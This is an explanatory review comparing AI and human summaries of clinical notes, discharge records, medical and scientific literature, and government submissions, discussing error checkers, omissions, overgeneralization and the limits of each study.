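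The results conflict mainly because the studies used different kinds of human summary. The conversation study and the 2023 study used the reference summaries that came with their datasets. The 2026 study in which people did better used official summaries and researchers' own abstracts, and it did not test conversations or computer code. On current evidence, models make fewer unsupported claims than the writers of many dataset references, but somewhat more than people who know the material or write carefully.

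### Can the checkers be trusted?

All these figures depend on how well a program recognizes unsupported claims. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked each sentence of a news summary against its article and agreed with human labels on 94% of 880 sentences. That is about as much agreement as we can expect, since two people who labeled the same 269 sentences agreed on only 87% before they settled their differences.

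Even so, a small rate of false alarms matters when real errors are rare. Suppose 5% of sentences are unsupported, and a checker catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It will report

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925

or about 9%, nearly twice the true rate. More than half of the flagged sentences would be fine. Such a checker can still rank two systems correctly if it makes false alarms equally often for both.

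Checkers can also miss errors. On one set of news summaries, *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports that people found a mix of faithful and unfaithful sentences in 28% of summaries, while five model judges found one in 14% on average. The researchers think the models missed subtle local errors. But people labeled at most 25 summaries from that set, so the 95% interval around their 28% runs from about 14% to 48%, and some of the gap may be due to chance.

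### Omissions don't appear in an error count

A summary can avoid factual errors by leaving things out. "Marlby council held a vote on Tuesday" is faithful to the story about the swimming pool but useless as a summary. Error counts measure only faithfulness, so a model that deletes every claim it is unsure about will score better even if its summaries become less informative. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues suspected that this happened when their models revised their own drafts.

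Omissions may be more common than hallucinations. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts. Omissions are also harder to catch, since the summary contains no claim to check.

The two studies with human baselines also disagree about completeness. In the conversation study, the human references again scored below the leading models, with completeness scores out of 100 of 15.1 on meetings, 17.7 on media interviews, 38.7 on everyday conversations and 49.1 on screenplays. In the other study, raters judged the human summaries more informative. The low scores may reflect what the writers were trying to do, since a reference written as a brief label for a long meeting will fail a completeness test even if it is accurate.

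Even if every statement in a summary is true, an omission can leave readers with a false belief. A summary that mentions the Marlby pool's £90,000 loss but not its £400,000 repair bill would pass a fact-check, but its readers might conclude that a modest yearly subsidy could keep the pool open.

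## Do doctors prefer model summaries of medical text?

Doctors have rated a model's summaries of short clinical notes above those of medical experts. They were evenly split between model and human summaries of whole hospital stays, and they preferred specialists' summaries of medical research. Their judgment is useful because they can tell a harmless omission from a dangerous one. Three studies asked them to rate that danger directly.

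### GPT-4 and short clinical notes

The result researchers cite most often in the models' favor comes from *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024). The team tested eight models on four tasks. The models used the findings section of a radiology report to write the "impression", a short statement of what matters most. They also cut patients' questions to 15 words or fewer, listed patients' medical problems from intensive-care progress notes, and turned conversations between doctors and patients into an assessment and plan.

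The team adapted general models to each task in one of two ways. It either trained a small set of added weights or put worked examples in the prompt. The examples were the items in the dataset most similar to the one being summarized, along with their human summaries. Even one example usually raised the automatic scores considerably. General medical training was less useful. A version of the model Alpaca with extra training on medical questions and answers did worse than ordinary Alpaca. GPT-4 with as many examples as would fit in the prompt did best, so the team compared its summaries with the human ones.

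Five radiologists judged the radiology reports, and five hospitalists (doctors who look after hospital inpatients) judged the patient questions and progress notes. Each doctor saw 100 pairs of summaries per task, without knowing which was the model's. They rated on a five-point scale which summary captured more of the important information, contained less false information, and contained less unimportant information. The result covers only three of the four tasks because the team left out the doctor-patient conversations, which were too unwieldy for the doctors to read in quantity.

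Doctors preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of the judgments and the human one in 19%, and saw no difference in the other 45%. This is usually reported as the model being equivalent or superior 81% of the time, but the human summaries were equivalent or superior 64% of the time. Splitting the ties evenly gives the model a 58.5% win rate, which is a clear lead but a smaller one than readers might infer from the 81% figure.

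These also aren't overall preferences, because no one asked the doctors which summary they would rather use. A doctor might well choose a wordier summary that included one more diagnosis. Later papers still describe the results as overall preferences. For example, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, from October 2026, cites the study as showing that doctors frequently preferred GPT-4's summaries.

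GPT-4's summaries were significantly more complete than the human ones on all three tasks, at about the same length. They had significantly fewer errors on two tasks and were significantly more concise on two. The exception for conciseness was radiology, where the prompt had no word limit, only an instruction to use "minimal text".

All ten doctors also co-wrote the paper. They weren't told which summaries came from the model, which should have limited any bias toward it. At least one doctor guessed the source of a summary wrong, assuming the model had invented a urinary tract infection that was actually in the human summary.

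### Errors and possible harm

The team counted three kinds of fabricated information. The table gives the percentage of summaries with each.

| Kind of error | GPT-4 | Medical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets something ambiguous | 6% | 9% |
| Changes a fact so that it is wrong | 2% | 4% |
| Adds something that can't be inferred from the source | 5% | 12% |

Some of the human errors were plain mistakes, such as writing "left" for "right" in a radiology report. Others were matters of interpretation. One patient's question mentioned "diabetes and neuropathy", and the human summary changed this to "diabetic neuropathy", which implies that the diabetes caused the nerve damage. GPT-4 kept the patient's wording, but it made other mistakes, including adding eosinophilia (a high count of one type of white blood cell) to a list of problems.

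The widest gap is in additions, but some of these may have been true. A radiologist writing an impression has seen the scan and often the patient's earlier scans, while GPT-4 had only the written findings. The doctors were told to disregard phrases such as "not significantly changed from prior", which covers the obvious cases. But the doctors couldn't know whether an unsupported diagnosis came from elsewhere in the patient's record, so even the urinary tract infection might have been real. Without the additions, GPT-4 still had the lower error rate in both remaining categories.

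To estimate harm, the team took 27 radiology reports and 44 progress notes for which the doctors had seen a difference in completeness or correctness between the two summaries. It told reviewers which summary was worse and asked them to rate the harm that might result if a hospital used it, by extent (none, mild or moderate, severe or death) and likelihood (low, medium or high). The human summaries scored worse on both, at 22% against 16% for extent and 14% against 12% for likelihood. The team calculated these percentages over all the summaries, assuming that the pairs it hadn't selected would do no harm. With judgments on only 71 pairs, gaps of six and two points are weak evidence that the model's summaries are safer. They do suggest that the model, though ahead on completeness and correctness, wasn't also making a few very dangerous mistakes.

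### Who were the medical experts?

Doctors wrote the radiology impressions and problem lists during routine care, some as early as 2001, to get patients treated while others waited. Van Veen and colleagues cite evidence that physicians can spend up to two hours on documentation for every hour with patients. The impressions and lists are reference summaries, although their writers were far better qualified than Reddit users.

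By contrast, three medical experts condensed the patient questions specifically for the dataset, and a doctor checked the results. The doctors in the study still found GPT-4's versions more complete, so hurried writing can't be the whole explanation. But extra care makes little difference in a question of 15 words.

The sources were also short. The radiology findings averaged 52 to 160 tokens, depending on the dataset, which is a paragraph at most. The progress notes averaged about 1,000. A summary of a long patient record would help a busy doctor more than a shortened paragraph would.

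Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024 and questioned whether the evidence supports the claim that models outperform medical experts. Seventeen of the studies summarized radiology reports, and 15 used intensive-care data. Only one specified that its model had to combine several documents. Most of the studies with human ratings used 50 documents or fewer. The study by Van Veen and colleagues was more thorough than most because it was the only one to assess risks to patients. The reviewers suspect that researchers chose tasks because the data was available, and they doubt that hospitals need to automate radiology impressions.

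### Summaries of a whole hospital stay

A discharge summary tells the doctors who take over a patient's care what happened in the hospital. It is a more demanding test because the writer has to draw on notes by many people over several days. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, compared summaries by physicians and GPT-4 Turbo for 100 randomly chosen stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each summary from the notes on that stay. A physician had written the other version when the patient went home.

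Twenty-two senior physicians judged the summaries without knowing who had written them. Fourteen were hospitalists, who write such summaries, and eight worked in primary care or nursing facilities, where doctors receive them. Two hospitalists checked each summary for errors against the full set of notes. The same two hospitalists and two of the receiving doctors also rated each summary's quality.

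| Measure | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Conciseness (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| – inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| – omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| – hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Possible harm per error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
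| Possible harm of whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The doctors had no significant preference between the two, and the difference in overall quality wasn't significant either. But the model's summaries were significantly more concise and coherent, and significantly less comprehensive. In 2026, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found the same split between style and content in newer models.

GPT-4 Turbo made 1.09 more errors per summary than the physicians, and omissions made up about four-fifths of that difference. The hallucination rates weren't significantly different. The physicians' rate was slightly higher, possibly because they knew things about their patients that weren't in the notes.

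Half the ratings came from receiving doctors, who hadn't done the error check, so the even split in preference may reflect errors they missed. But they may also have been happy to lose details they didn't need. Both the primary-care and the nursing-facility doctors rated the model's summaries as more concise, which a doctor seeing a new patient may value.

The average error was equally harmful in the model's and the physicians' summaries, but the model's summaries were more harmful overall, probably because they contained more errors. Across the 100 summaries, GPT-4 Turbo made about 291 errors and the physicians about 182. The model made only one more error that could cause permanent harm (a score of 4 or more), with six to the physicians' five. Ten of these eleven errors were omissions. For both groups, the average harm score for a whole summary was below 1, the level of emotional distress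 or inconvenience. One of the model's summaries scored 4 or more overall, and none of the physicians' did.

The study suggests that hospitals could use the model's summaries after a person has reviewed them. That makes sense, but the reviewer would mostly be looking for missing facts, and a physician who treated the patient is more likely to notice them than someone who knows only the notes.

The physicians' lead on comprehensiveness is more impressive given how busy many of them are. A discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes to write, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. In one survey, 44% of hospitalists said they were too busy to write good ones.

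The study excluded hospital stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes, which might have been harder for the model to summarize. The reviewers may also have recognized some of the human summaries, because they contained more abbreviations and more blacked-out personal details.

### Rewriting for the patient

Models did best when a physician had already decided what was important. *Large language models improve readability and quality*, a study presented at the Society of Hospital Medicine's 2026 meeting, tested after-visit summaries, the instructions that patients take home. Microsoft Copilot (running on GPT-4) and Gemma 3n, a small Google model, each wrote summaries for the same 50 patients from the hospital course, the physician's account of the patient's stay. The study compared these summaries with the ones the patients had received.

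Five physicians judged the summaries without knowing their source. They used a standard checklist that rates how easy patient materials are to understand and how clearly they tell the patient what to do.

| Summary | Understandable | Actionable | No potential for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 66.1% | 56.7% | 80% |
| Copilot | 85.5% | 70.9% | 96% |
| Gemma | 87.5% | 74.1% | 90% |

On a second scale, the models also scored higher for accuracy, completeness and the other qualities, with the widest gaps in clarity and tone. The physicians saw potential for harm in ten of the human summaries, two of Copilot's and five of Gemma's. Only the difference between Copilot's summaries and the human ones was reported as significant.

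The instructions favored the models because the prompt called for much of what the checklist scored: avoiding jargon, focusing on the patient and writing for a sixth-grade reader. The physicians had written their summaries for patients during ordinary work, before the study began. Only one rater scored each patient's summaries, so the study can't show whether a second physician would have seen the same dangers. Physicians' ratings of clarity also don't show how much patients understood, which the studies of plain-language summaries tested directly.

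The result shows that even a very small model can make a physician's text easier to read without obvious damage, but not that the model could have worked out from the raw notes what the patient needed to know.

### Headache specialists and the research literature

The human writers had much better conditions in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*. Ten specialists, with an average of about 22 years in medicine, each answered one clinical question, such as how to treat cluster headache. Each wrote 200 to 300 words with about ten references, in the style of a review for a respected journal. They knew their colleagues would judge the results and weren't allowed to use AI for the writing.

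Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions using a system that searched PubMed, a database of medical research. The system turned each question into a search, fetched abstracts, discarded the irrelevant ones, summarized each of the rest, and combined those summaries into an answer. A headache specialist had helped refine the prompts using three other questions.

Each specialist then judged the four answers to each of five questions, but never judged their own answers. For correctness, completeness and conciseness, an answer started with 10 points and lost one for each flaw. The specialists also scored how useful each answer was.

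| Writer | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

The specialists scored significantly higher than GPT-4o on every measure, and significantly higher than Llama on all but correctness. None of their differences from Sonnet was significant. The closest was usefulness, where the specialists scored 0.80 points higher (p = 0.057), with an implied 95% interval of about zero to 1.6 points. The study was too small to tell whether the specialists' answers were much more useful than Sonnet's or hardly more useful at all.

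The specialist's answer was the first choice in 26 of the 50 judgments, about twice the number expected by chance with four answers to choose from. If first place earned four points and last place one, the specialists' average score of 3.1 means that they beat a typical rival about 70% of the time, and Sonnet's 2.68 means that it did so 56% of the time.

However, all 50 judgments concern just ten human answers. A few especially good or bad ones could have changed the result.

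The raters also correctly identified the human answer 64% of the time. The researchers say the raters sometimes found this difficult, but guessing would have been right only 25% of the time. Raters who recognized a colleague's work may have favored it. They may also have assumed that the best answer was the human one, since many said they had identified the human answer by its focus, completeness or choice of references. When they were wrong, they usually chose Sonnet's or GPT-4o's answer.

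The raters' comments add detail that the scores missed. They valued writers who interpreted the evidence as a clinician would, judged which treatments were ready for use, and cited the trials that had established them. One rater noticed that a summary said "midbrain" where its source said "mesencephalon", and took the plainer word as a sign of a human writer. Some of the models' answers were identifiable because the models called them systematic reviews. Another rater correctly identified the human answer but thought GPT-4o's might be more helpful because it gave dosing ranges.

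The specialists did better partly because they had better access to the evidence. The system retrieved only abstracts, while raters praised details from the body of a paper. Sonnet lost fewer points than the specialists for fabricated content and none for fabricated citations, so fabrication wasn't its main problem. The specialists lost the fewest points for misreading sources and for leaving out important concepts.

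The models wrote their answers in early 2025, and several generations of stronger models have appeared since. A current model that could read full papers might close the gap. Sollini, Pini and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Human researchers are superior to large language models* that people were better at writing a medical systematic review, which is a longer version of the same kind of work.

### Short notes on single research papers

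Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, tested a smaller research task, writing short notes for an annotated bibliography. A professor of public health and a dentist with a recent master's degree in public health each wrote notes on 15 widely cited papers, and ChatGPT did the same using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Two epidemiologists who specialize in reviewing evidence judged the notes, so the study didn't test practicing doctors' preferences.

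The judges found no significant difference in how well people and ChatGPT captured a paper's main points, but they found more errors in ChatGPT's notes.

| Rating | Judge 1: ChatGPT | Judge 1: people | Judge 2: ChatGPT | Judge 2: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 64% | 83% | 36% | 73% |
| Multiple errors | 18% | 3% | 44% | 7% |
| Discusses the paper's quality and context | 73% | 27% | 80% | 10% |

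Both judges found fewer errors in the human notes, but the difference was significant only for the second judge, who was stricter. Neither judge was truly blind, since the first had produced the GPT-5 notes himself and the second correctly guessed the source of 71 of the 75 notes.

Some of the gap exists because ChatGPT's notes covered more. An annotated bibliography is supposed to assess each paper and relate it to other research, which the human writers mostly didn't do. They therefore avoided mistakes like GPT-5's warnings of "selection bias" in six notes where the correct term was "publication bias". But GPT-5 also made a worse error, describing a paper on human papillomavirus when asked about one on diagnosing jaw disorders. The published ratings combine the three ChatGPT versions, so they don't show whether GPT-5 was more accurate than the older two.

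The professor took about 14 minutes to write each note and the dentist about 21, while ChatGPT took seconds. Those times appear to exclude reading the paper. Each writer spent about as long on 90 words as a hospital physician may have for an entire discharge summary.

### Why do the results differ?

Two differences between the studies could explain most of the pattern. One is whether the writer condensed one text or combined many. The other is whether the human summary was routine work or was written carefully for readers who would judge it.

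| Source | Human summary from routine work | Human summary written with care |
|---|---|---|
| One text | Model ahead on clinical notes and after-visit summaries | Model more complete on patient questions; people more accurate on research papers |
| Many texts | No preference on discharge summaries, but more omissions by the model | Specialists preferred on headache research, though not significantly ahead of Sonnet on scores |

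The discharge summaries are the most informative case because they were routine work, like the radiology impressions, but the model no longer did better than people on content. This suggests that the amount of source material matters, which fits the 2026 finding that people's lead grew with the length of a scientific paper. The notes on single papers suggest that the care people take matters too, since the model made more errors than people even though it had only one text to read. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* found that models and experts did about equally well on another single text, a consensus document about treating injuries to the meniscus, the cartilage in the knee.

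This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different models, raters and scoring methods. The writers' knowledge is another possible cause. A physician who has treated a patient for five days knows which of a hundred notes turned out to matter, and a headache specialist knows which trials changed practice. That knowledge helps most when there is a lot to choose from, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the amount of source material.

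To help explain why the model's discharge summaries left out more than the treating physicians' did, researchers could give the same notes to hospitalists who had never met the patients and allow them as much time as they wanted. If the hospitalists' summaries left out as much as the model's, the treating physicians' advantage would probably be their knowledge of the patients. If the hospitalists' summaries left out much less, the model would be missing information that a careful reader could find in the notes.

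## What do comparisons in science, law and government show?

People did better than models in most of these comparisons. The clearest win for models was over summaries that peer reviewers had written for a different purpose. Some of the results are old, including a widely reported Australian government trial from early 2024.

### Peer reviewers' summaries of research papers

Peer reviewers often summarize a paper briefly before they criticize it. In *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?*, Fonseca and Cohen (2024) compared these summaries with ones by GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2. Most of the papers were about AI. The researchers adjusted how many sentences they asked for with each paper, so the models' summaries were as long as the reviewers', at about 113 tokens.

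For 30 of the papers, two graduate students in language processing read the abstract and three unlabelled summaries, one by a reviewer and one by each model. They chose the best and the worst alternative to the abstract, and could name more than one. The table's vote counts are calculated from the percentages Fonseca and Cohen report.

| Writer | Votes for best | Votes for worst |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviewer | 11 (17%) | 22 (36%) |
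| Llama 2 | 26 (40%) | 17 (28%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 28 (43%) | 22 (36%) |

The models got 83% of the votes for best summary, but they wrote two of the three summaries, so random choices would have given them 67%. If the students had kept to the same proportions when comparing the reviewer's summary with one model's at a time, they would have picked the model's about 71% of the time. GPT-3.5 also got as many votes for worst summary as the reviewers did. The two students agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance (kappa was 0.06 for best summary and 0.17 for worst).

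Fonseca and Cohen write that they are not claiming the models' summaries are better. They think the votes reflect what each writer was trying to do more than how well they did it. Reviewers of the same paper made different, fairly arbitrary choices about how much to say and which parts of the research to cover, and none of them was trying to replace the abstract. A reviewer might skip the background and describe one experiment in detail because the review goes on to criticize it. Such a summary could suit the journal's editor and still lose this test. The students gave coverage as their reason for 64% of their choices of best summary, and a summary that covers the same points as the abstract will look complete to someone who has just read the abstract.

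An automatic comparison had the same problem. The team used ROUGE, the word-overlap score, to compare each summary with a second reviewer's summary of the same paper. Reviewers scored 35.6, GPT-3.5 36.4 and Llama 2 37.4, so the models' summaries matched a reviewer's wording slightly more than another reviewer's summary did. Fonseca and Cohen attribute this to reviewers rewording more. About 67% of the word pairs in reviewers' summaries don't appear in the paper, compared with 34% to 40% for the models. Two people who rephrase the same paper will seldom choose the same words, so a model that keeps more of the paper's wording can overlap with each of them more than they overlap with each other.

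The students never saw the full papers, so they could have missed false statements about anything outside the abstract. Actelligent Capital supported the work.

### What a press office needs

The press team at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science*, writes 250- to 350-word summaries of new papers for reporters. The team spent about a year, mostly in 2024, testing whether ChatGPT Plus could write them. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the trial, discussed it with Fogarty in *What a ‘Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI* and in The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases*.

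The writers nominated about 64 papers that they had already summarized. They chose some because they expected difficulty, such as heavy jargon or a controversial subject, and others because the topic was fun. ChatGPT summarized each paper from three prompts, ranging from a general request to one based on the team's own template. The writer of the original summary then scored ChatGPT's from 1 to 5 on questions such as how compelling it was and whether it could go out to reporters. The average scores were all between 2 and 3.

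That is a poor score, but it isn't a direct comparison, because nobody scored the human summaries. The judges also knew which summary was the model's and were comparing it with their own work. Eisenstadt defends this choice of judges by arguing that someone who has covered a study will notice if a summary leaves out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice. That is a good reason to trust them on accuracy, but a weaker one for trusting them on whether a summary is compelling, since writers may simply prefer their own style.

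The writers' complaints are more informative than the scores. ChatGPT called studies "groundbreaking" so often that the team eventually told it to stop. When asked to summarize two papers together, it covered only one. For a paper that reported a correlation between childhood weight and schizophrenia, it suggested the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". Eisenstadt points out that an editor would have to read the study to catch the error, which would use up much of the time saved.

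She describes ChatGPT's general weakness as transcribing without translating. It could restate a paper in simpler language, but it didn't explain how the work fitted into earlier research. It did better on review articles, and she thinks this is because their authors had already interpreted the research. Models that wrote after-visit summaries had a similar advantage because they worked from a physician's account.

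The trial probably understates what ChatGPT could do at the time. The team barely changed its prompts all year and never showed ChatGPT examples of good summaries, although such examples helped considerably in the tests on clinical notes. The trial also used no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Fogarty mentions a later and much larger OpenAI study in which experts wrote the prompts and judged newer models' output. By her account, the models' work on writing tasks was at least as good as the human's about half the time. Those tasks weren't all summaries, and Eisenstadt replied that such a rate would still leave her team with too much editing.

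### Claims that grow in the summary

The schizophrenia headline turned a correlation into a cause. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured a subtler kind of exaggeration in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category without saying how many, as in "parental warmth is protective"
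- reported the result in the present tense, where a past-tense claim would cover only the people studied
- recommended an action

For example, one abstract reported that a procedure on leg veins "was safe" and could be performed successfully in patients with no conventional surgical options. DeepSeek's summary said that the procedure "is a safe and effective treatment option" for these patients.

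The most useful results are for 100 abstracts from leading medical journals. Of these abstracts, 20% contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows the percentage of summaries that contained a generalized conclusion when the models were simply asked to summarize.

| Developer | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 34%, GPT-4 Turbo 50% | ChatGPT-4o 65%, ChatGPT-4.5 41% |
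| Meta | Llama 2 51% | Llama 3.3 89% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 19% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40% |
| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek 46% |

Each company's newer models generalized more than its older ones, except for ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human preferences, which can reward confident wording, also favors claims that sound widely applicable, but they didn't test this.

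The researchers recommend Claude for summarizing science because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. The evidence for that advice is weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than for the older versions. Its 40% is almost the same as the 41% for ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that did differ. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, which fall on either side of the usual 0.05 cutoff. But the paper's stated cutoff for this analysis was 0.025, and both p-values are above it.

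Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by 90%. The share of DeepSeek's summaries with such a conclusion rose from 46% to 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with its share falling from 31% to 24%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the output least random, cut the odds by 76%.

#### Models against expert summaries

The team compared model and human summaries of 100 full articles on clinical studies. The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts write for other doctors. These summaries contained generalized conclusions about as often as the articles did. The odds of containing such a conclusion were 4.85 times as high for summaries by GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the human summaries (95% confidence interval, 3.06 to 7.70).

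The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread. The odds of something with probability p are

odds = p / (1 − p)

and when the thing is common, a large ratio of odds corresponds to a much smaller ratio of probabilities. Suppose 30% of the human summaries had a generalized conclusion. Their odds would be 0.43, and 4.85 times that is 2.08, which is a probability of 68%. The models would then generalize a little over twice as often as the experts. The paper's result for Llama 3.3 shows how far the two ratios can diverge. It describes the model's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to generalize, although the raw figures of 89% and 20% differ by a factor of about 4.5.

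The pooled figure also combines widely different results for individual models. Compared with the human summaries, the odds were about 2 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 times for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times for DeepSeek.

#### Is a broader claim an error?

Peters and Chin-Yee judged only the wording of each claim, not whether the evidence supported it. Many readers would accept some of the changes they counted. For example, a study found that drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" it. A reader deciding whether to drink coffee needs the finding to apply to the present.

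Other changes remove information a doctor would need. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. It specified two doses, a period of 26 weeks and the patients' other treatments, and reported that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Someone who relied on that sentence wouldn't know which doses the trial had tested, for how long, or alongside which other treatments.

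The human writers here were specialists with no obvious reason to exaggerate. Peters and Chin-Yee note that university media offices may have more incentive to hype findings, so models' summaries might compare better with their press releases.

### Summaries of about 25 words

Some review articles include a sentence or two under the most important papers in the reference list, explaining what each one contributed. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected 35,626 of these notes, mainly on biology and medicine. They then had five publicly downloadable models write their own notes from the papers' abstracts, giving the models five examples and the length of each human note.

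The comparison relies on automatic measures, some of which appear below, and nobody rated the results. "New word pairs" is the percentage of consecutive word pairs that don't occur in the abstract.

| Writer | Average words | Reading grade | New word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 25 | 15.3 | 86% |
| Gemma 3 | 29 | 19.2 | 77% |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 18.1 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 19.7 | 74% |
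| gpt-oss | 62 | 23.8 | 81% |
| Qwen3 | 153 | 22.9 | 81% |

Only Gemma came close to the requested length. Qwen's average is so high partly because some of its outputs ran on enormously. The models' notes were also harder to read than the abstracts they came from, which had an average reading grade of 16.2. Lyu and Ke suspect that the models used too much jargon, but sentence length matters as well. The reading grade is the Flesch-Kincaid score, an estimate of the years of schooling that a text requires:

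grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Sentences by gpt-oss averaged 38 words, compared with 22 for the researchers' sentences. That difference accounts for about 6 of the 8.5 grade levels between them. A user could probably close much of that gap by asking for shorter sentences.

The models did better at choosing content. Many papers had notes from several researchers, so the team could compare how closely the models' notes matched a researcher's with how closely researchers' notes matched each other. On one measure of similar meaning, Gemma scored 0.566 and the researchers 0.564. On shared wording, the researchers scored slightly higher than Gemma and beat the other models by more. Gemma therefore seems to have chosen roughly the same content as another researcher would, although it had only the abstract and the researchers could draw on the whole paper.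 The team had also turned off the reasoning mode in the models that had one.

These notes also have their own purpose. One of them, in a review of farm-animal genetics, is about a study that located a gene affecting milk production in dairy cattle. A careful expert wrote the note for readers who needed the broader point, so it leaves out milk and describes the paper as showing how a method can be applied to genetic mapping "in farm animals". Under the rules that Peters and Chin-Yee used, this sentence would probably count as an overgeneralization, since it is in the present tense and extends a result about cattle to other animals.

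### Reviews of many papers

Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that OpenScholar, a system that searches the scientific literature before it answers a question, did well against people with doctorates. But judges preferred ChatGPT's answers to the human ones in only 31% of cases, because ChatGPT's covered too little. When asked to cite recent research, ChatGPT and similar models invented references in 78% to 90% of cases.

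Access to the right papers mattered here, as it did when headache specialists competed with models that could read only abstracts. But OpenScholar's answers were also much longer, averaging 1,447 or 706 words depending on the version, while the human answers averaged 424. This comparison therefore doesn't show whether OpenScholar would also win at equal length.

### Submissions to an Australian inquiry

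The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, hired Amazon Web Services to test whether a model could summarize public submissions. The trial ran from 15 January to 16 February 2024, according to the agency's statement in interest.co.nz. It tested Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Ten staff members of varying seniority summarized the same submissions from similar instructions. Reviewers who hadn't been told that the exercise involved AI then scored all the summaries on five criteria:

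- coherence
- length
- references to ASIC
- references to regulation
- identification of recommendations

The human summaries scored 81% and the model's 47%, according to a news report quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. People did better on every criterion and every submission, especially at finding references to ASIC documents in a long submission.

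Three of the five criteria concern finding specific things in the text, so a well-written summary could still do badly if it left out a passing mention of ASIC. That is a sensible standard for an agency that wants to know what people are saying about it, but it differs from judging which summary describes a submission better. ASIC's staff also had an advantage in recognizing which passages concerned their agency.

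ASIC acknowledged in its report that the trial covered one model, at one time, on one kind of task, with prompts selected for that task. Riotact (2024) quotes this passage, along with the assessors' view that the model's summaries could create more work because staff would have to check them. The assessors also thought the original submission presented the information better in some cases. Either they had learned about the AI by then, or this was a different group of assessors.

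Amazon noted that other promising models had appeared during the trial and might perform differently, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*. This was a fair point, though Amazon had a commercial interest in making it. ASIC also expected later models to do better, but it discontinued the experiment, according to IDM's *ASIC calls a halt to GenAI test*.

More recent tests on official documents had less one-sided results. In CJR's 2025 test on local government meetings, which the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported, most of the chatbots beat people on short summaries, but all of them did worse than people on long ones. In 2026, the official summaries of EU laws were still better on content than those written by five leading models.

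### The comparisons side by side

| Text | Human writer | Judge | Models | What was scored | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research papers (Fonseca and Cohen) | Peer reviewers | Two graduate students per paper | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B (2023) | Best alternative to the abstract | Models |
| Papers in the *Science* journals (AAAS) | Press officers | The same press officers | ChatGPT Plus (2024) | Fitness for release to reporters | People, though their summaries had no scores |
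| Clinical studies (Peters and Chin-Yee) | Medical experts | Trained coders | GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek (2024–25) | Broadened conclusions | People |
| Biomedical papers (Lyu and Ke) | Researchers | Automatic measures | Five open models (2025) | Wording, readability, similarity to researchers' notes | People on readability; Gemma 3 about level on content |
| Inquiry submissions (ASIC) | Agency staff | Blind reviewers | Llama 2 70B (early 2024) | Five criteria, mostly about finding information | People |
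| Local government meetings (CJR) | CJR's team | CJR's team | Four chatbots (2025) | Facts and hallucinations | Most chatbots on short summaries, people on long ones |
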